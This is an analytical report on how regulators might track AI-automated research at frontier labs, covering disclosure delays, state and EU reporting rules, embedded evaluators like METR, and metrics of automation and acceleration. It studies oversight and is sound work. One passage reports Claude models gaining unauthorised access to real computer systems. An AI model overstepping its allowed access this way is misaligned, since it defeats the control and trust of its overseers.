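| Model 2 | July | 14 August, from Anthropic's risk report | Two to six weeks |
| Model 3 | August or September | 5 November, from METR | Five weeks to three months |
| Model 4 | September or October | 5 November, from METR | Up to two months |

The training dates in the table come from the Indian Express. Brinsa explains that METR instead dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones. That day falls after training ends, so the table somewhat overstates the gap between internal availability and disclosure. Even so, the three models finished training about six weeks apart. At that pace, a company that reported every six months could build and replace several models between reports.

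Analysts who leave out unreleased models get a different picture of progress. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put its acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

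A general index may also miss what matters about a model built for research. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). But on Anthropic's test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 a wide range of general skills.

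### Which date counts as internal deployment

Companies introduce models gradually, so a trigger must be tied to a precise event. The day on which most employees get access is a good candidate because a company can look it up and nobody has to interpret it. But a rule based on that date would miss models that are never widely deployed. Anthropic, for example, did not expect to deploy Model 1, another of its unreleased models, widely even among its own staff. The rule would also miss a small team that used a model to train its successor.

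An earlier possible trigger is a model's first use in research on more powerful models. Anthropic probably records this date already, since its trial rule bars such use for 14 days after training. But this trigger could produce too many reports. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and most of them probably do little research.

A minimum level of use would screen these out. For example, a company might have to report a model once it accounts for 5% of the company's spending on AI agents. METR saw figures for Anthropic's agent spending over time, so at least one company could apply such a rule. The regulator would need to count closely related versions together, or a company could keep each one below 5% by dividing the work among them.

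### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53 regulates the internal use of models more directly than any other law now in force. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the office in writing. Each developer must also publish a framework that explains how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

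The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. In published documents, a company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, national security or the company's cybersecurity. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, follow California's model closely. New York gave the oversight role to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require independent audits, which could check whether a company kept its framework's promises about internal use, though a yearly audit might examine events that are a year old.

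The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the European AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release the model in the EU. In the report, they have to consider whether the model can automate AI research. But the duty to report depends on release, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

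| Rule | Report bearing on internal use | Recipient | Timing | Redactions | Likely disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly, or on the company's own schedule | Summary stays confidential; published documents may omit trade secrets and security details | Up to 3 months, 1.5 on average |
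| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, plus audits | State authorities and auditors | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California | Similar to California; longer for audits |
| EU Code of Practice | Report on each released model | European AI Office | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Only where national security law requires them; public summary may omit commercial secrets | As long as the model was in internal use before release; unlimited if never released |

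The averages assume that a model enters use at a random point in the quarter and that the company assesses it immediately. In the hypothetical power grid case, the company began using the model ten months before the feared outcome, so a quarterly report would leave at least seven months of usable warning. At double speed, the report could leave only two months, which is too short for a government that needs six months to respond.

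Those estimates also assume that the summary mentions the milestone, and SB 53 gives a company little reason to include it. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A company could hand most of its research to AI, conclude that the risk of such an incident was unchanged, and report only that conclusion. California requires companies to report incidents sooner, within 15 days of discovery, but a model doing its research work well doesn't count as an incident.

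Officials therefore lack figures on automation itself. In October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect, Sarma and colleagues found that no systematic reporting existed "from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors" on the share of research that AI automates, the computing power that companies allocate to AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements in models come from AI-generated ideas. The quoted phrase could mean that AI companies do not report these figures to chip makers, or that nobody across the industry reports them. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not fill the gap, because each company chooses its own measures and when to release them.

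### Other sources of information

Outsiders can learn about internal use in several other ways.

| Channel | What it can reveal | How late | How a company can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results for a model, sometimes staff experience with it | At release | Keep the model internal |
| Risk reports | Internal models, safeguards, pace of research | One to seven months | Redact |
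| Securities filings | Spending, staff numbers, material risks | Up to four and a half months for a quarterly report | Judge a fact immaterial, or stay private |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows | Unpredictable | Limit who knows; threaten legal action |
| Compute and hiring data | Rough size and mix of research inputs | Often months | Lease computers privately; advertise fewer jobs |
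| Incident disclosures | A model's existence and what went wrong | Days to months | Fail to look; call the incident minor |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily use and internal data | Days for the evaluator, longer for the public | Redact; restrict or end access |

Companies publish system cards with their releases, so a model that stays internal may never have one. Anthropic's risk reports do cover internal models, and without the August report the public might not have heard of Model 2 until November. Readers who want an outside review wait longer. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the report, and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, after twelve weeks. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was already a generation behind when it appeared in May. It covers Claude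 Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

Redacting a report can change its message as well as remove detail. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, while the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". A regulator who relied on the public version would have been misled about how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

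Securities filings are harder to distort, because a listed company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors. US-listed companies file quarterly accounts within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end. These might show spending on computers rising much faster than spending on staff, but not which models the staff use. A company preparing to list, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, must also describe its main risks in a prospectus. Private companies file no such documents.

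Whistleblowers can reveal information that reporting forms don't request, but no one can count on them to come forward. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An ordinary engineer who notices that AI agents now run the experiments would not clearly be protected, and might see no danger worth reporting.

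Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups use public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ. These estimates don't require the companies' permission, but they are hard to interpret. If a company's research staff shrank while its progress held steady, automation would be a likely cause. But Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up, so staff numbers alone would not have shown how much AI contributed.

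Incidents sometimes reveal a model that outsiders did not know about, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, but a company can only disclose the incidents it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, which the company reported on 30 July, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic found them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, after an evaluation had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure, which lasted eleven months before the August report disclosed it. Anthropic completely redacted a further incident in that report.

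### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its systems. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees this role. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and broadly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In principle, they can learn of a new model when the staff do. If they were allowed to tell a regulator, this would reduce the disclosure delay to days.

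METR had narrower access under earlier arrangements. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026, leaving many months between the two. For its study of Anthropic's research pace, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR analysed company data and held about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report.

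The October terms are much stricter on the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and do not need permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot block its publications but may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

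Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the volume of internal documents to take up most of their time.

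That objection is weaker if the evaluators have a narrow job. Six people might fail to find every safety problem at Anthropic but could easily record when a new model enters research use. METR's independence is a separate concern, because KSL reports that it accepts no payment for evaluations but does accept free access and usage from the companies it assesses. OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, but unless every leading company admits them, a trigger based on their findings would bind only the companies that volunteered.

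### The case for confidentiality

Companies have two good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Methods that speed up research are valuable trade secrets, and publishing them could make the whole industry faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, gave both reasons for the redactions to METR's report in a post on X, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He argued that a "roadmap for others to go faster" would worsen the risks METR was worried about, which is a serious argument for anyone who fears rapid progress.

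It applies less to the facts a trigger needs. A company could tell a regulator when a model entered research use, how many staff had access and what share of computing power the model's agents consumed, without revealing how it had trained the model. Rivals who learned even the date might realize they were behind and hurry, but a company can report it confidentially. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

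Sharing secrets with more people makes leaks more likely. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of sensitivity, from public to siloed within the organisation. METR nonetheless disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Companies also leak, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the risk from a handful of extra people should be compared with the risk from the hundreds or thousands of employees who already know.

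Publishing only industry totals helps keep each company's figures confidential, but if only three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for its two rivals. A total also cannot show that one company has crossed a threshold while the others have not, so a regulator would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the sum. If a company refuses to provide them, legislators can compel it. thezvi backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress ask for METR's full, roughly 100-page report.

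## Measuring how much research work AI does

A regulator that can compel companies to report figures must also decide which ones to request. AI companies already measure how much of their research AI does, but the results depend heavily on the method. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, but by the company's own rating AI led only 26% of research and development work in August.

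### Counting code and agent hours

Merged code is code a company has accepted into the shared codebase behind its products and systems. To calculate AI's share, Anthropic divides the merged lines it can attribute to Claude by all merged lines. It considers the result conservative because its tools miss some of Claude's lines and people did not type all of the remaining ones. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. Before February 2025, AI's share of merged code was in the low single digits.

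A share above 80% has little room left to rise, so it would now make a poor trigger. Lines of code per engineer have no such ceiling. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which includes a year when output had already started to climb. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

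How much it overstates the gain is disputed. One argument for taking the figure seriously is that engineers would not choose to produce so much code if it were worthless. Suppose that they used to spend half their time on code, and that their output follows a standard economic formula:

output = √(code × other work)

If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Sceptics reply that AI writes longer code for the same job and that much of the extra code does little for research. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If half of Anthropic's new lines are padding, code grows fourfold and output only doubles. If half of the remaining lines have almost no value, output grows by a factor of only 1.4.

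Some of the extra work is useful but would never have been done without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no company would have assigned someone to it for four years, so the fixes did not save four years of labour.

OpenAI counts the running time of its AI agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent running around the clock completes three workdays a day, so this is slightly more than one agent running constantly for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

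Use is also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day for agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Total use could therefore rise quickly because a few people started running dozens of agents, even if most of their colleagues worked much as before.

### Rating tasks one by one

Economists who study automation usually start with O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research, so Epoch AI published a more detailed list in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them.

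Epoch rates AI's role in each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, and at level 3 it does large parts under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, so a list of human tasks could miss what matters.

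OpenAI used Epoch's list to sort the text its agents produced. Code was the largest category in January 2026 and had grown further by August. Technical help and experiment monitoring also grew, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. This fits what researchers expected when Epoch interviewed them in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They disagreed about how fast automation would come, but all of them focused on software engineering.

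Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch's scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company computes it:

1. Anthropic samples about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranges them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude researches how staff carry out the tasks and how much of the work AI does.
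4. A separate copy of Claude assigns an automation level.

The 26% is the share of work at level 4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic intends to publish the figures regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The rise probably looks more sudden than it was, because the scale has only whole numbers. Suppose that on a finer scale, half of all tasks moved from 3.4 to 3.6 in six months. After rounding, the share at level 4 would jump from zero to 50%, although AI's role had barely changed. Anthropic could avoid this by using a finer scale.

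Anthropic's February figure uses tasks from its July records, so it appears to describe how AI would have fared on a later list of tasks, which leaves out any work that staff had stopped doing by then. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two further weaknesses, the lack of a standard method across companies and the use of AI systems to judge AI work. A new version of Claude might rate the same work differently, so the index could change even if the work had not.

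A more direct measure of autonomy is how often people have to step in. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Asking staff and timing them

Surveys are the easiest way to find out whether AI makes researchers more productive. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases.

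Chan and colleagues explain how such answers can be too high or too low. A new tool may impress people more than it helps them, but people who have grown used to it may expect more and report smaller gains. Researchers may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer consider them part of their job.

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known check on self-reports. Experienced open-source developers brought their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions when it reviewed Anthropic's February survey. If Anthropic's staff misjudged the effect by the same proportion as the developers, the fourfold gain they reported would be about 2.7-fold. This is a rough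 guess, since the developers used much weaker models and most had little practice with them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that newer models speed developers up, reversing the earlier slowdown. METR also concluded that its trial method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster, so the raw results probably understated the gain. Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer showed how productive they were. METR is exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records.

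### Why a high share need not mean faster progress

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to a research project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project used to take ten hours and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. The eight hours of automated work shrink to 0.8 and the other two hours are unchanged, so the project takes 2.8 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two hours, so the speed-up could never exceed five times.

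| Share of work sped up (p) | Speed-up when s = 10 | Speed-up when s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

Extending AI to more tasks makes only a moderate difference when AI is slow, but the last few per cent of tasks matter most when it is very fast. At a hundredfold speed, automating 100% of tasks instead of 95% makes the project about six times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate almost everything and still wait on one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. If AI then took over that activity, progress could accelerate dramatically while the automation figures barely changed.

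Neither of Anthropic's percentages can stand in for p, because the index rates tasks and does not measure the hours people once spent on them. The ceiling on the overall speed-up would be about 1.4 times if AI sped up only the 26% of work that it leads, and ten times if it sped up all of the 90% in which it at least collaborates. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code. At the time, Anthropic's public estimate of its speed-up was still below twofold.

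Anthropic found that human review became the bottleneck once engineers produced more code. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time, and computing power to matter more as other limits ease. In the ten-hour example, the work that AI could not speed up grows from 20% to 71% of the researcher's time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the work in a project stays the same, but companies can change it. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer read proposed changes to its code, and it estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If a company let the AI reviewer replace the human one, p (the share of the work that AI speeds up) would rise and research would go faster, but people would know less about the code. A regulator worried about human control would want to know about that decision even if research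 did not speed up.

### What to require each quarter

These measures change as staff hand work over to AI, and they may rise some months before measured acceleration does. Quarterly reports can still show late that a trigger has been crossed. Anthropic's index gained about 13 points a quarter between February and August. If the trigger had been 10% and the index had passed it just after one report, the next report would have shown about 23%.

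The confidential reports that Chan and colleagues recommend would cover how companies divide their computing power, the capital share of their research spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert research. Chan and colleagues define the capital share as:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A company that spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it spends another $1 billion on agents, the share rises to 80%. Spending that $1 billion on training instead would have the same effect, so a regulator would also need to know how much computing goes to agents working for the company's own staff. Comparing that amount with the computing that serves customers helps separate automation from ordinary growth.

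Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time between tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. If a company started such a log now, the automated work would take up little of the recorded time because AI has already sped it up. In the ten-hour example, the log would show 29% rather than 80%. That would understate AI's effect so far, but it would correctly show that speeding up the same tasks further could bring only another 1.4-fold gain.

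Chan and colleagues point out that companies may want to understate automation if a high figure brings restrictions. They may also want to overstate it when they are selling coding tools.

| Measure | What else can move it | How a company could keep it low |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged code | Automatically generated files | Leave AI-written lines unlabelled |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Agents that run for longer without doing more | Count more employees as researchers |
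| Share of work that AI leads | A different judge or task list | Add a token human step, so that the task stays at level 3 |
| Staff estimates of their own gains | Novelty, rising expectations | Survey the teams that use AI least |
| Capital share | Chip prices, larger training runs | Book agents' computing as a product cost |
| Researchers' time | New company priorities | Record time spent directing agents as design work |

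OpenAI's headcount includes people who manage research projects or build infrastructure, so its ratio would probably be higher if it counted only scientists. Including them is reasonable, but a rule would have to specify in advance who counts.

Work can also move out of a measured category without any attempt to deceive. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and its training experiments' computing use on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. If a regulator limited agents' computing on one model, researchers would probably switch to another, so a trigger should apply to agents' total computing across all the company's models.

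The figures are harder to manipulate if outsiders do the measuring. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics. An evaluator could keep a fixed sample of tasks, rerate all of it each quarter with the same judge, and have people check some of the ratings. New tasks would go into a second sample so that the first stayed comparable from quarter to quarter.

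Chan and colleagues also propose listing what AI may do without human approval. Such a list would be easier to check than any percentage. It would record, for instance, whether an agent may start a training run or change production code. A regulator could require companies to give notice within days of removing an approval step, without waiting for the quarterly report. Staff might still approve every request without reading it, so inspectors would need to examine a sample of real approvals and how long each took.

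## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

A company can hand most of its research to AI without its models improving any faster, so usage figures cannot settle whether progress has sped up. Measuring that takes two steps. An analyst first compares the recent rate of progress with the rate over an earlier baseline period:

acceleration = recent rate ÷ baseline rate

The analyst then estimates how much of the difference AI caused, which means judging what would have happened without it.

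Even the first step depends heavily on the baseline. In 2026 Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year. If its later models gained 26 points in a year, the acceleration would be 1.9. If the true baseline rate was 20% higher, the acceleration would be only 1.6.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. The study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi quotes METR's list of the evidence it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, staff numbers, the computing power used in training, spending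 on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed staff and met often with the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with its team.

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from the public version. METR could describe the missing evidence only in general terms, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should.

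Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check might have been useful because a company could speed up its progress without any help from AI by moving computers from safety work to capabilities. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

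METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team agreed. The table gives the main estimates.

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
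| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. An index has to estimate how hard each task is to combine results into one score. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a large advance if the analyst assumes that those tasks are spread far apart in difficulty, and as a small one if the analyst assumes that they are bunched together. The newest models differ mainly on the hardest tasks, so this assumption probably affects the recent rate more than the baseline. METR said that most of the alternatives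 fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot rule out an acceleration close to 1.1.

Including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its baseline look slower than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could be misleading. Policymakers would want to know which explanation is right, because 1.4 is well short of a doubling.

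METR's report, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists further reasons its estimate might be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has at times understated the models' real-world effect.

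### A single jump or a faster rate

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 AECI points above the line Anthropic had fitted to its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, scored only about one point above the line. These scores support a single jump rather than a change in the underlying rate.

A one-time jump and a lasting change in the rate become easier to tell apart over time. If scores had risen by the usual 13.6 points in a year plus a single jump of 5.8, the average rate over that year would have been 1.4 times the baseline. Over two years it would have been 1.2 times the baseline, and it would have kept falling. With a lasting change in the rate, the ratio would have stayed the same.

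Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information indicating that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus models. If its size explained the jump, progress might have slowed again with later models.

METR's access to newer models made that less likely. Models 2, 3 and 4 stayed above the old trend line, and including new internal models raised the estimate of acceleration. METR was also confident that Anthropic had not begun scaling up training compute faster. The doubt was reasonable in the spring, when the public had only Mythos Preview as evidence, but it is much weaker now.

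### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but training compute may still account for a large part of Anthropic's overall progress. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute contributes to progress each year, but it could explain a speedup only if the company began more than tripling its compute each year.

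METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a company would need to greatly increase some other input to go much faster. That input could be AI labour, more staff or an unusually good idea.

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It believes that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Interviews suggest that AI helps staff test more ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff used to leave some ideas untested when coding each one would take a day or two, and that they now test far more with AI's help. But Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought AI made them about 12 times as fast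 at their own work.

The calculation that turns a share into a speed-up depends on how the causes combine. If they add up, AI's share applies to the extra progress:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If they multiply, as they would if a company hired more researchers and AI made each of them faster, the share applies to the exponent:

1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67

The remaining causes then contribute a factor of about 1.14, since 1.67 × 1.14 is about 1.9. Either way, Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, with AI accounting for a speedup of about 1.7 times. The next table gives the results for other values. In each cell, the first number is the result if the causes add, and the second is the result if they multiply.

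| Measured acceleration | AI caused half | AI caused 80% | AI caused all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 / 1.22 | 1.40 / 1.38 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 / 1.38 | 1.72 / 1.67 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 / 1.67 | 2.44 / 2.28 | 2.8 |

When progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the method of combining the causes makes little difference, and uncertainty in the measured acceleration and in AI's share of it matters much more. If AI's share is 80%, a company's progress would have to reach 2.25 to 2.38 times the old rate, depending on the method, before AI alone accounted for a doubling.

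A policy therefore has to specify which figure it uses. If a government is worried about how little time it has to react to new models, the total rate is the right one, because models arrive sooner whatever the cause. If it is worried that AI has begun to drive its own improvement, it needs the AI-attributable figure. That figure is harder to establish because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, when it might have hired more people instead.

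### Epoch's public index

Among released models from all companies, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The frontier therefore rose at roughly the same rate after October 2025 as before, while Anthropic's own rate nearly doubled.

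Epoch AI found an earlier speedup in the public index, whose best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch's broader study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), examined four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that steepens over time, and compared how well each predicted results not used in the fitting. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

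OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, when AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. Progress can therefore nearly double because researchers find a better method, with little help from AI. Most of METR's baseline period falls after that speed-up, so Anthropic's doubling is not simply the same speed-up measured again, unless Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than its rivals.

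The index can rise at a steady rate even if Anthropic has sped up, because it tracks the best model from any company. A company that is behind can speed up without changing the top score, but only until it catches up. If it gains 26 points a year while the leader gains 14, it closes a six-point gap in six months. After that, the index should rise at the new leader's pace, provided that company releases its models.

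If a company released every model exactly three months after first using it, outsiders would measure the same rate of progress as the company, three months late. The two rates differ only if the delay grows or the company never releases some of its models. Suppose a company's best model scored 150 in October 2025, and a year later its best released model scored 164 and its best internal model 176. Outsiders would calculate a rate of 14 points a year, and the company would calculate 26.

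Anthropic was in this position by November 2026. Nobody has shown the same for OpenAI or Google, because METR's study covered one company.

Combining companies' figures can also make progress appear to accelerate when no company has sped up. Todd gives an example using revenue, which some people treat as a measure of AI's usefulness. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same effect appears if one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year. Total growth then rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third.

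### Disputes over the measurement

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, responded to METR in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He cites two other industry researchers, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were also speaking for themselves. Between them they objected that the study lacked empirical rigour and that spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than capabilities, seems to drive Anthropic's progress.

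Ball blames the lack of rigour largely on the redactions. METR would probably agree that outsiders cannot check its conclusions, and it warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. thezvi replies that the AECI figures are only the part of the case that METR could publish, and that METR implies the full case is stronger. That may be true, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so it might not settle the question.

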